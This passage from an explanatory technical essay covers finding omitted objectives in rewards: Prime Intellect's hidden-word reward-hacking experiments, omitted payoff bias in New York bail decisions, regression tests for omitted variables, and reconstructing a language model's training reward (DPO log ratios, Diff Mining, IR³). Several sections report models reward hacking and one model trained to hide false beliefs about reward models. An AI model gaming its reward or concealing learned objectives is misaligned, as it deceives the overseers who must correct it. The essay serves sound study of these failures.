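| COVID, political cost omitted | 45.2 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

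Each detector did poorly on at least one task, and nobody could have known in advance which to use. The COVID row, the only one with an objective left out entirely, has both the worst result and one of the best. Perhaps the range did better there because the larger network differed from the reference mainly at a few decisive moments, such as when it imposed restrictions early. With only 10 to 23 policies in each task, the figures are rough. These detectors also measure only how unusual a policy is, so designers can use them to decide where to look but not to determine whether the reward is to blame.

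Language models also have many habits before reinforcement learning begins, so a behaviour seen afterwards may not come from the reward. One check is to use the model from before training as the reference policy and see whether it already showed the behaviour. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, shows why the result needs careful interpretation. The company trained a small language model to write stories about an ancient forest while secretly rewarding it for using a particular word, with a separate 100-step training run for each word.

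| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent of stories by the last step and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it, as long as the model has some chance of producing it. The evidence covers only six words, and the lowest starting rates are uncertain. All six starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so they may come from 640 sampled stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once. Still, a designer who stopped training at step 30 would have seen the reward for "midnight" dominate and might have missed the equally large reward for "copper".

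With "whisper", a designer could make the opposite mistake and overlook an effect of the reward. The trained model used the word constantly, but the original model already used it in 84 percent of stories, so the designer might put it down to habit. But using the word also raised the reward. When a behaviour was common before training, the reward may encourage it too, and its frequency can't rise much further to show this. Scoring the same story with and without the word would show whether the reward favours it.

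In other experiments, Prime Intellect rewarded the word "silver" while the model tried to follow explicit writing rules, such as using no commas. When a response earned credit only by passing every rule, the model almost never succeeded, and "silver" appeared in half the responses after 38 steps. When the model earned partial credit for each of seven rules, it could improve steadily at the task, and "silver" took 77 steps to appear in half the responses. Banning the letter "v" made "silver" spread faster, even though the word breaks that rule, because the ban made the legitimate task harder to improve at.

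Prime Intellect argues from this that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics, and that a badly specified reward is only part of the explanation. The results do show that training dynamics determine how soon a fault becomes visible. But every one of these hacks depended on a reward that the experimenters had added for the hidden word. Designers therefore can't rule out a fault in the reward just because nothing went wrong in another run on an easier or harder task.

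### Apparent mistakes and missing payoffs

In the cases so far, the designers knew the reward and only had to compute it. Economists who study human decisions have a harder problem, because they have to guess what the decision maker was trying to achieve. A judge, doctor or manager who seems to be making mistakes may be pursuing a goal that the economist left out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, call this problem omitted payoff bias. It resembles omitted-variable bias in regression, but it arises because the missing quantity affects what people value.

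Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges in New York City who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law requires these judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges had made 758,027 such decisions. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants that the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear.

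Judges who release high-risk defendants may misjudge the risk, or they may know the risk and tolerate it. To separate these explanations, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them more or less at random. A strict judge who ranked defendants correctly would jail everyone a lenient judge jails, and then the riskiest of the rest. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the second most lenient fifth could have made all their extra detentions among the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only about a third came from that group.

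Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated a policy of releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, missed court appearances, which they call "crime" in the New York results, fell by 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the jail population could fall by about 42 percent without increasing missed appearances. These figures rely on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear, 58 percent of the reduction in missed appearances remained.

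An algorithm that looks only at missed appearances is optimizing a proxy, and it could be beating the judges by sacrificing something they care about. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked several candidates:

- *Other crimes.* Judges might be trying to prevent violence, whatever the law says. But the simulated policy also reduced rearrests by 11.1 percent, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent.
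- *Racial equity.* Black and Hispanic defendants made up 90.1 percent of the simulated jail population, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. A version that kept each group's numbers in jail no higher than under the judges reduced crime by almost as much.
- *Jail capacity.* Judges might release risky people when the jails are full. Making the algorithm match the city's actual release rate in each three-month period changed little.

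These checks cover only goals that the researchers thought of and could measure. They had no data on defendants' jobs or families, for instance, which some judges may have considered. To address such goals, they turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia that gave guidelines based on predicted risk to a randomly chosen half of 16 judges. These judges' decisions matched the recommendations much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already balancing risk correctly against other goals would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is suggestive, but judges might also follow official guidelines out of deference, or to protect themselves if a release goes wrong.

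Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail deliberately, because bail decisions have few goals. They say the same method would be foolish for sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. An algorithm that predicted reoffending better than a judge would not show that the judge was sentencing badly.

### Testing for mistakes without knowing the goals

Checking goals one at a time cannot rule out one that nobody checked. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, instead asks when at least one goal of a broad kind could explain a person's decisions. In the bail case, this covers every judge who dislikes both releasing people who fail to appear and jailing people who would have appeared, however the judge weighs the two. Such a judge jails defendants whose risk of failing to appear seems to be above some cut-off. The judge may also have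 private information, such as a defendant's manner in court.

If the judge's beliefs about risk are accurate, the people released from any group must on average be below the cut-off, and the people jailed from any group must on average be above it. So for every pair of groups that share a cut-off:

failure rate of those released from one group ≤ failure rate of those jailed from the other, had they been released

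A violation means that the judge is ranking defendants wrongly, and no private information can excuse it.

Nobody can observe what share of jailed defendants would have missed court, but lenient judges' cases put an upper limit on it. Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 percent of defendants with no record of missed court dates, and another 18 percent of that group go free and fail to appear. Even if everyone jailed would have failed to appear, the rate for the whole group can't exceed 28 percent. A strict judge with similar cases jails 40 percent of the group, and another 12 percent go free and fail to appear. The defendants this judge jailed who would have failed to appear are therefore at most 28 − 12 = 16 percent of the group, or 40 percent of those jailed. Now suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants who do have a record of missed court dates, and 45 percent of them fail to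 appear. This judge has released people with a 45 percent risk of missing court while jailing people whose average risk was at most 40 percent.

This counts as a mistake only if both groups share a cut-off. A judge who was, on principle, more reluctant to jail people with a record could have made these decisions deliberately. The test therefore needs an exclusion restriction, an assumption that certain characteristics affect the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. In an earlier version of the paper, Rambachan (2022) proves that if every characteristic can affect the judge's goals, or if nothing limits what the jailed defendants might have done, some goal and some private information can generally explain any pattern of decisions. The restriction is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said observers of human behaviour need.

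Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. An algorithm used other judges' decisions to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, and Rambachan then checked for violations between high and low bands. The table gives the share of judges who failed, after correcting for multiple tests.

| Characteristics that may affect the judge's goals | Judges who failed |
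|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 32% |

At least a fifth of these judges therefore made decisions that no accurate judge would make, even one who treated defendants differently because of their race and age. Kleinberg and colleagues could not draw conclusions about individual judges because they pooled the judges' decisions, which required assuming that the judges had the same goals and equally good private information. A judge can pass Rambachan's test and still have made many mistakes, because the test sets only loose limits on what jailed defendants would have done if released.

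Failing the test doesn't prove that a judge made a mistake either. The test checks two assumptions together, that the judge predicts accurately and that the excluded characteristics don't affect the judge's goals. A judge who spares defendants with young children could fail despite predicting perfectly, if those choices happened to line up with the risk bands. Rambachan recommends repeating the test with different restrictions to see how far a judge's goals would have to vary before the decisions made sense. Allowing for race and age made little difference here, so an omitted goal connected with either is an unlikely explanation.

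The pattern of violations also suggests prediction errors. For every judge who failed, the largest violation involved defendants in the two highest or two lowest risk bands. Wherever the data were informative, the judges acted as though these defendants differed less in risk than they did.

Rambachan then simulated replacing these judges with an algorithm that weighed missed appearances against unnecessary detention. Replacing them only for defendants at the extremes of risk never worsened the worst-case outcome, whatever the weights, and sometimes improved it by as much as 20 percent. Replacing them for all defendants could worsen it for some weights. The judges may have known things that the algorithm did not about medium-risk defendants, for whom the test had found no mistakes.

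## Statistical tests for omitted variables, applied to rewards

When the scoring test suggests that the problem lies in the reward, the designers still have to find out whether a term is missing and which one. Statisticians face a similar problem in linear regression, which predicts an outcome y from a weighted sum of measured variables, using the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. If an analyst leaves out a variable that affects y, the weights on the others can be wrong. This is omitted-variable bias, the regression counterpart of the omitted payoff bias in the bail study.

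### How an omission distorts the other weights

Suppose that y = 2x + 3z, and that an analyst has data on y and x but not on z. Suppose also that z averages 0.5x. We can write z as 0.5x + v, where v is the part of z that is unrelated to x, and substitute:

y = 2x + 3 × (0.5x + v) = 3.5x + 3v

Regressing y on x alone therefore gives a slope of 3.5 instead of 2. The extra 1.5 is really the effect of z, which tends to be high when x is high. In general,

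bias in the slope on x = (effect of z on y at a given x) × (average rise in z per unit of x)

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call these two factors the impact and the imbalance of the omitted variable. If either is zero, leaving out z does not bias the slope on x.

Collecting more data makes an estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias from an omitted variable. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (Furia and Torkar, 2025) gives the example of a study of how the choice of programming language affects code quality. If skilled programmers prefer certain languages and the study doesn't account for skill, part of the apparent effect of language is really the effect of skill, however many programs the study includes.

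An analyst who can't measure skill can still try to work out the direction of the bias. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (Strezhnev, 2026) describes this as common practice. If skill improves code and skilled programmers favour language A, impact and imbalance are both positive, so the regression makes A look better than it is. A finding that A produces worse code would still hold, because correcting the bias would make A look even worse. If skilled programmers avoid A, the regression makes A look worse than it is.

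The analyst can't estimate either sign from the data, because nobody has measured skill. They must already believe that skill is the missing variable, that it improves quality among programs written in the same language, and that A's users have more of it. If the regression includes other variables, such as project size, these beliefs must hold after controlling for those variables. A second omitted variable could also bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and then the sign of the total bias depends on which bias is larger.

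### Ratings in place of outcomes

To apply regression to a reward, designers need some measure of what people value, such as people's ratings of a sample of outcomes. The ratings then serve as y, the proxy's features as x, and an omitted objective as z. The regression finds the weights on the proxy's features that best predict the ratings. Each outcome's residual is its actual rating minus the predicted one. If the residuals follow a pattern, people may be responding to something the proxy's features don't capture.

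The table shows people's ratings of six runs of the box-moving robot, whose proxy counts only progress. Each rating equals progress minus twice the breakage, though the designers don't know this. The best prediction of the rating from progress alone is 1 + 0.5 × progress.

| Run | Progress | Breakage | Rating | Predicted rating | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
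| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A unit of progress is worth 1 to these people, but the regression estimates its value at 0.5. Breakage has an impact of −2 and rises by an average of 0.25 for each unit of progress, so the bias is −2 × 0.25 = −0.5. The proxy gives progress the right weight, and its only fault is the missing breakage term, but a designer who saw the 0.5 might conclude that the weight is twice what it should be. Halving it would change nothing here, because progress is the proxy's only feature, but in a reward with other features it would add a second fault.

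The residuals are a better guide. Runs 2, 4 and 6 got lower ratings than predicted, and a designer who watched them would see that each broke more things than the other run with the same progress. Plotting the residuals against progress would not help, because regression always removes any straight-line trend between the residuals and the variables it includes. Such a plot can reveal only a curve or a change in spread.

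The designer therefore has to plot the residuals against a variable outside the proxy. Their slope against breakage is −1.5, which is too shallow because the weight on progress has already absorbed part of the effect of breakage. If the designer first subtracts the part of each run's breakage that its progress predicts, the slope becomes −2. Adding breakage to the regression also gives it a weight of −2, and restores the weight on progress to 1.

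Real ratings are noisier than these, and designers may have dozens of candidate features to search through. Researchers have automated this search for the rewards of language models. Someone who tests 40 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent level will find about two that seem to matter, so any promising feature needs a second test on new ratings. The candidates may also be hard to tell apart, as breakage and noise would be in a house where they always rise together.

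*RewardVerse* (2026) reports residuals of this kind for a model that scores videos. On average, the model's scores were 0.77 points higher than people's ratings. A constant excess doesn't matter if the scores are used only to rank videos, since it raises every video's score equally. But the residuals differed by quality: the model scored too high on 15 of the 16 qualities and 0.23 points too low on rhythm. A designer might investigate rhythm first, though with only 15 ratings per quality the difference could be partly chance.

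### Tests that need no candidate

In 1969 the economist James Ramsey proposed a test, RESET, that doesn't require the analyst to guess what is missing. The analyst runs the regression, squares and cubes its predictions, adds these powers as extra variables and runs it again. If the original model has the right form, the powers should improve the fit no more than chance would. An F-test compares the errors of the two regressions to check whether the improvement is larger than that.

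RESET detects curvature. If breakage rose with the square of progress, the plot of average ratings against progress would bend downwards, and the squared predictions would capture the bend. But in the table, the average ratings at progress 4, 6 and 8 are 3, 4 and 5, which lie on a straight line. RESET would not detect the omission in these runs, however many similar runs were added. It has no power against an omitted variable whose average is a linear function of the included ones, however much people care about that variable.

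It is hard to say how often an omission will leave detectable curvature. According to *The relative effects of dimensionality and multiplicity of hypotheses on the F-test* (2015), dropping variables generally leaves a nonlinear relationship unless the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. But the paper also predicts that when the included variables are few compared with the number of underlying ones, an ordinary F-test will usually work about as well as it would in a correct model. This suggests that the departures from linearity are often slight. A reward usually has few features compared with the number of things people care about, so passing RESET is weak evidence that the reward is complete.

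A failure on RESET is ambiguous too. People may care less about each extra unit of progress, in which case the reward needs to be nonlinear in progress rather than include a new feature. Some curvature is also harmless. *What No First Stage Can Detect* (2026) compared RESET with a test aimed at the bias in one particular estimate. In a design whose curvature did not bias that estimate, only RESET raised false alarms.

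Jerry Hausman's 1978 test can detect some omissions that RESET misses. It compares two estimates of the same slope. One is precise but wrong if an omitted variable is related to x. The other is less precise but still right on average in that case, usually because it uses an instrument, a variable that changes x but has no other connection with y. If nothing is missing, the two estimates should differ only by chance.

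For example, suppose people give longer chatbot answers higher ratings, and the designers suspect that thoroughness is the real reason. An editor could pad or trim each answer by a random amount without altering its content. The random edits can serve as an instrument, because they change length but are unrelated to thoroughness. Suppose the ordinary regression gives a slope of 3.5 with a standard error of 0.1, and the estimate based on the edits is 2.1 with a standard error of 0.5. Hausman's statistic is the squared difference divided by the difference in variances:

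(3.5 − 2.1)² / (0.5² − 0.1²) = 1.96 / 0.24 = 8.2

If nothing were missing, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so the designers can conclude that something related to length is missing, but not that it is thoroughness. With fewer ratings they might have missed the problem, since a standard error of 1.0 on the second estimate would reduce the statistic to 2.0.

Randomizing a feature doesn't help if that feature causes the omitted one. Suppose the designers make the robot work at randomly chosen speeds, and working faster makes it break more things. Both estimates of the value of progress include the harm from the extra breakage, so they agree and the test doesn't detect the omission. Hausman's test is therefore better suited to thoroughness, which merely accompanies length, than to a side effect of doing more of what the proxy rewards.

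*Linear Regression Beyond Covariance* (2026) proposes a newer test based on fourth-order cumulants, which describe features of a distribution, such as heavy tails, that averages and correlations don't capture. The test can detect an omitted variable even when every relationship is linear. It can't detect one that is normally distributed, because its fourth-order cumulant is zero, or several whose contributions cancel. Nonlinearity, or noise that is larger for some cases than others, can make the test reject a model that omits nothing.

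### How strong an omission would have to be

Designers who find no missing term may still have overlooked one that could mislead them. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result.

Suppose the designers regress ratings on length and a few other features, and the slope on length is four times its standard error (a t-value of 4). The regression has 400 degrees of freedom (the number of ratings minus the number of fitted weights). By the usual standards this is strong evidence of an association, and the designers might decide to reward length. Could an omitted variable account for all of the association?

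Cinelli and Hazlett measure the strength of an omitted variable by two shares. One is the share it explains of the variation in length that the other features leave unexplained. The other is the corresponding share for the ratings, after also allowing for length. The omitted variable can reduce the slope to zero if

√(share of ratings × share of length / (1 − share of length)) = f, where f = t / √(degrees of freedom)

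The robustness value is the answer when the two shares are equal:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f is 4/20, or 0.2, which gives ½ × (√(0.0016 + 0.16) − 0.04) = 0.181. An omitted variable could account for the whole slope if it explained 18.1 percent of the remaining variation in both length and ratings, but not if it explained less than that share of each. Explaining 9.7 percent of each would be enough to make the slope lose statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

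The shares needn't be equal. An omitted variable that explained all the remaining variation in ratings would need to explain only f²/(1 + f²), or 3.8 percent, of the remaining variation in length. Robustness depends more on the share of variation in ratings that length explains than on sample size, and in a large sample even a very weak relationship can have a high t-value. With 40,000 degrees of freedom, the same t-value of 4 gives a robustness value of only 2 percent.

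Whether 18 percent is reassuring depends on what might be missing. Hosman, Hansen and Holland (2010), in *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits*, suggested comparing the hypothetical variable with measured ones, which they called benchmarking. They reanalysed data on 5,735 critical-care patients, in which a heart-monitoring procedure was associated with hospital stays about 12 percent longer, and dropped the measured variables one at a time to see how far the estimate moved. Dropping an indicator for a do-not-resuscitate order moved it by 1.2 standard errors. A measure of blood oxygenation was much more strongly related to who received the procedure, but dropping it moved the estimate by only 0.4 standard errors because it explained so little of the length of stay.

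The choice of benchmark can decide the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett use a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured during attacks on their villages favoured peace more. The estimated effect was 0.097 on an index from 0 to 1, with a robustness value of 13.9 percent. An omitted variable as strongly related to injury and attitudes as gender would reduce the effect to about 0.075, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 0.03. But Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, calculate that a variable only a fifth as strong as the person's village would turn the effect negative, to −0.068. They think such a variable is unlikely because attackers singled out particular villages but had little ability to choose targets within them, which could not be learned from the regression.

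Benchmarking can also mislead if analysts use a measured variable's apparent strength without correcting it. Cinelli and colleagues simulated a case in which the true effect was zero, with two equally strong and independent confounders (variables related to both x and y), one of them unmeasured. The regression gave an effect of 0.5. Using the measured confounder's apparent strength as a benchmark suggested that another one like it would reduce the effect only to 0.31, rather than to zero. Leaving out the second confounder had made the first look weaker than it was, and Cinelli and Hazlett's formal bounds correct for this. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) raises the related concern that earlier methods can lead to wrong conclusions when the measured variables are correlated with the omitted one.

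Ratings often need a further correction. Strezhnev considers studies in which everyone in a group shares the same value of x, such as their county's exposure to rising seas. An omitted property of the county can't explain why people in the same county disagree. In one study, allowing for this raised the robustness value from 7.4 to 12.7 percent. If 30 people rate each of a robot's runs, the ratings of each run form such a group. An omitted feature of the run can't explain why its raters disagree, so an uncorrected robustness value will be too low.

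Linear regression may be too simple for language-model outputs, whose features can combine in complicated ways. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the omitted-variable formula to flexible machine-learned models:

bias = scale × strength with the outcome × strength with x × alignment

The data determine the scale, and the analyst must assume values for the other three. Alignment is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in predicting the outcome and those it causes in predicting x. When it is zero, even a very strong omitted variable causes no bias. For example, let u follow a standard normal distribution, with x = u² and y = θx + u. Then u explains everything left over in both x and y, but leaving it out does not bias the estimate of θ, because u and u² are uncorrelated. Analysts who don't want to make assumptions about alignment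 can set it to 1 to get a cautious upper limit on the size of the bias. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on simulated data based on a question at Booking.com, whether selling customers an extra product makes them book again. Loyal customers might both buy the product and book again, and the company may not have measured loyalty adequately.

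Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, adapted the formula to panel data, which follow the same units over time. A difference-in-differences study compares how outcomes change in a treated group and an untreated one. Designers could use this approach if they changed the reward for some tasks and not for others. Wang and colleagues applied it to teenage employment in counties where the minimum wage rose in 2007. The estimated effect was −2.77 percent before adjusting for measured differences between counties and −3.66 percent afterwards. The formula breaks this change down exactly:

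0.0089 = 0.194 (alignment) × 0.117 (strength with employment trends) × 2.548 (strength with treatment) × 0.154 (scale)

The two groups of counties differed greatly, but these differences explained only about 1.4 percent of the variation in employment trends among the untreated counties. Employment in the treated counties also fell by nearly 4 percent relative to the others in 2006, before the wage rise, and adjusting for measured differences barely changed that figure. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of unmeasured confounding.

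### Where rewards differ from regressions

An analyst studying x usually cares about z only because omitting it distorts the slope on x, but a reward designer cares about z for its own sake. If breakage had been unrelated to progress in the six runs, omitting it would not have biased the weight on progress, but the reward would still have given the robot no reason to avoid breaking things. A high robustness value for the existing weights is therefore not evidence that the reward is complete.

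Economists can often use existing records, but designers usually have to ask people for ratings and choose which outcomes to show them. Runs in a house with nothing fragile in it would again reveal nothing about breakage. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such gaps in demonstrations. In their example, a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The person was probably controlling the features that vary little across demonstrations. To judge how much variation is normal, Merker and colleagues simulated policies that optimized each feature and policies that ignored it.

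High variation may mean that the person doesn't care about the laptop, or that they care but were concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues point out that the demonstrations alone can't show which is true, so their robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards better than asking at random. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes using the same kind of detection to choose which preference questions to ask. Both methods depend on a list of candidate features.

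Raters also have blind spots. If people rate the robot from a video that doesn't show the broken crockery, their ratings will depend only on progress. The proxy will then fit the ratings with no residuals, because both omit breakage. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who overlooks a security flaw in code. The evaluator's feedback is then consistent with more than one reward. Designers can sometimes still infer the right one if they know what the evaluator believed about the code, but in practice they may not know which flaws the evaluator missed.

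The biggest difference is that a reward changes the behaviour it measures, while the omitted-variable formula treats the relationship between progress (x) and breakage (z) as fixed. In the six runs, breakage rose by 0.25 for each unit of progress. More generally, if breakage rises by d, each extra unit of progress changes the rating by 1 − 2d, which equals the fitted slope of 0.5 when d is 0.25. But an optimizer increases progress by any available means, including ones that break far more. Once d exceeds 0.5, further progress makes people worse off, yet a reward with the fitted weight of 0.5 still increases.

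*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated how an omission can turn into a spurious reward. In the simulation, a hidden variable made answers both better and longer, and people cared only about quality. A reward model fitted by regression on length and a noisy measure of quality gave length a weight of about 0.53, because length carried information about quality that the noisy measure missed. This weight was reasonable for predicting ratings of ordinary answers, but a policy trained on the reward could gain that much for each unit of length by adding words. A second reward model, which gave length almost no weight, removed the incentive. But the simulation was built so that length had no effect on preferences, an assumption that designers working with real ratings would have to justify.

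Optimization can also make an omission easier to find. Suppose the trained robot produces a run with progress 10 and breakage 6. The regression on the first six runs predicts a rating of 6, but people give it −2, so the residual is −8, four times the size of any in the table. Designers who collect ratings only before training would miss this. If they collect ratings afterwards and change the reward in response, the next round of training may change the relationship between progress and breakage again, so they will need new ratings to check the result.

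## Reconstructing what a language model was rewarded for

Regression on ratings works when designers can list the features that might matter. A chatbot's answers have far more properties than anyone could list, and the proxy is usually a reward model, a neural network that nobody can read directly. The designers may therefore not know what they rewarded, let alone what they left out. An outside auditor may not even have the reward model. Both can still infer something about what was rewarded by comparing the language model before and after training, because the answers that became more common probably earned more reward.

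### From probabilities to rewards

Engineers who train a language model usually add a penalty for moving away from the old model, which helps to keep its writing fluent. For a single prompt, training then maximizes

average reward − β × average of log(new probability / old probability)

where both averages are over the new model's answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

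*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out which policy does best. Consider a target distribution that multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and then divides by Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With some rearranging, the quantity above equals β × log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the new model and this target. Z doesn't depend on the new model, and the divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore the target itself:

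new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Suppose the answers to one prompt change as follows.

| Kind of answer | Before | After | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 2% | 8% | +1.39 |
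| Gives a plain reply | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Anything else | 58% | 52% | −0.11 |

Training favoured citing a source over a plain reply by 1.39β. If β is 0.1, that is about 0.14 points of reward. When β is small, a slight difference in reward can cause a large change in behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know β can compare the sizes of these effects but can't convert them into points.

The zero for plain replies means that their reward equalled β × log Z, a kind of average over all the answers to the prompt, not that they earned nothing. An answer can earn a positive reward and still become rarer if the others earned more.

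The result also depends on how the auditor groups the answers. Answers that cited a court case might have risen from 0.5 to 6.5 percent of the total, while answers with other citations stayed at 1.5 percent. Training would then have favoured court cases by β log 13, or 2.56β, and other citations not at all. An auditor who counted all citations together would get 1.39β and wrongly attribute it to citations in general.

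### When the change did not come from the reward

The formula assumes that training reached the best policy and that the network could adjust the probability of each answer separately. Neither assumption holds exactly in real training.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation, with no partial credit. A model that started with about a 3.5 percent chance of producing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned it. From the smaller model's log ratio, one would wrongly infer that the quotation had earned no reward, though it was the only behaviour rewarded. Partial credit for similar text can prevent this failure by teaching a model behaviour that it almost never produced before. Prime Intellect's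 "Tuesday" also spread from a lower starting rate, though a single word is easier to produce by chance than a whole quotation.

Training can also change behaviour that the reward ignores. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) rewarded two versions of a model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The versions differed in the data used at the end of pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns from large amounts of text. Both learned the arithmetic equally well. The overall rate of refusing requests fell by 16.9 percentage points in one version and 6.1 in the other, although the reward had nothing to do with refusals. An auditor who saw only the two models might conclude that the reward had penalised refusing.

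Even random rewards can improve a model. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards given for correct answers. Other model families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Clay and colleagues argue that the range of training prompts matters. If all the prompts are mathematical and the model usually gets them right, most of the random rewards go to correct answers. For this model, the log ratio would indicate that training had rewarded correctness, even though the rewards were random.

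A change between the two models therefore shows what training favoured, which may differ from what the reward favoured. Designers who still have the reward function can check for a difference by scoring the old and new behaviour with it, but an outside auditor can't.

### Finding the answers that changed

The log ratio measures how strongly training favoured a kind of answer, but someone has to think of that kind of answer first. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this search. It runs both models over about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text and, at each of the first 30 positions, compares the scores the two models give every possible next token (a word or part of one). The difference in scores is the log ratio for that token plus a constant for the position. The method then lists the tokens that appear most often among the 100 largest increases.

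Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then trained to hide them. The list included tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", near the top, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth because of a belief that reward models penalise one of its constructs. An auditor would learn that something about Kotlin had changed, but not what or in which direction. The list also depended on the text used. Names of colours, which related to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

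Other tools compare whole answers. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes its findings in plain language and tests each statistically. It reliably recovered changes that the researchers had planted. But the most visible change may not be the one the training was meant to produce. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Two comparison methods missed this. They correctly reported that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, and sometimes broke off or repeated themselves, but these changes were side effects of the training.

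### IR³: a reward rebuilt from samples

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete reward function from the two models' answers, then breaks it into parts that people can inspect. It doesn't need the original reward model or any records of training.

In the first stage, Beigi and colleagues collect one answer to each prompt from the trained model and four from the old one. They train a separate neural network to score the five answers and pick out the trained model's. The network picks each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

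An example with only two candidates from the earlier table, an answer that cites a source and a plain reply, shows why this recovers the reward. The chance of drawing this pair is 0.08 × 0.40 = 0.032 if the trained model wrote the answer with the source, and 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008 if it wrote the plain reply. The best possible guesser therefore picks the answer with the source 80 percent of the time, so it must score that answer log 4, or 1.39, higher than the plain reply. This is the log ratio from the table, obtained without calculating Z or the probability of any answer. The scores are in units of β and have an unknown constant for each prompt.

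Computing the log ratio directly from the two language models would avoid training another network. But Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that rewards defined this way tend to generalize worse than those from a separate scoring network, because they rely more on superficial cues in the wording. IR³ also needs a separate network for its second stage.

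Beigi and colleagues tested the first stage by training a language model on five known reward models in turn and comparing each reconstruction with the original. They summarize the result as a correlation of at least 0.89 in every case, but their detailed figures are a little lower. The rank correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, averaging about 0.86, and the ordinary correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. The reconstruction and the original agreed on which of two answers was better in 84 to 88 percent of cases. Reconstruction also needed a lot of data. In one test, the rank correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of answers to 0.89 with 50,000, and more data made no further difference.

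They then trained new language models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new models' answers to those of the original trained models in 46 to 49 percent of comparisons, so the two were hard to tell apart. This is weaker evidence than the correlations, because any trained model is the best policy for its own log ratio, whatever caused it to change. Even if a model had been trained on random rewards, a good reconstruction would reproduce its behaviour.

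The second stage takes the reconstructed reward apart. Just before it produces a score, the network represents each answer as a long list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. The individual numbers usually mean nothing to a person. Beigi and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features chosen from a large learned set. Because the score is a weighted sum, it splits in the same way:

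reward ≈ constant + sum of (weight of feature × activity of feature)

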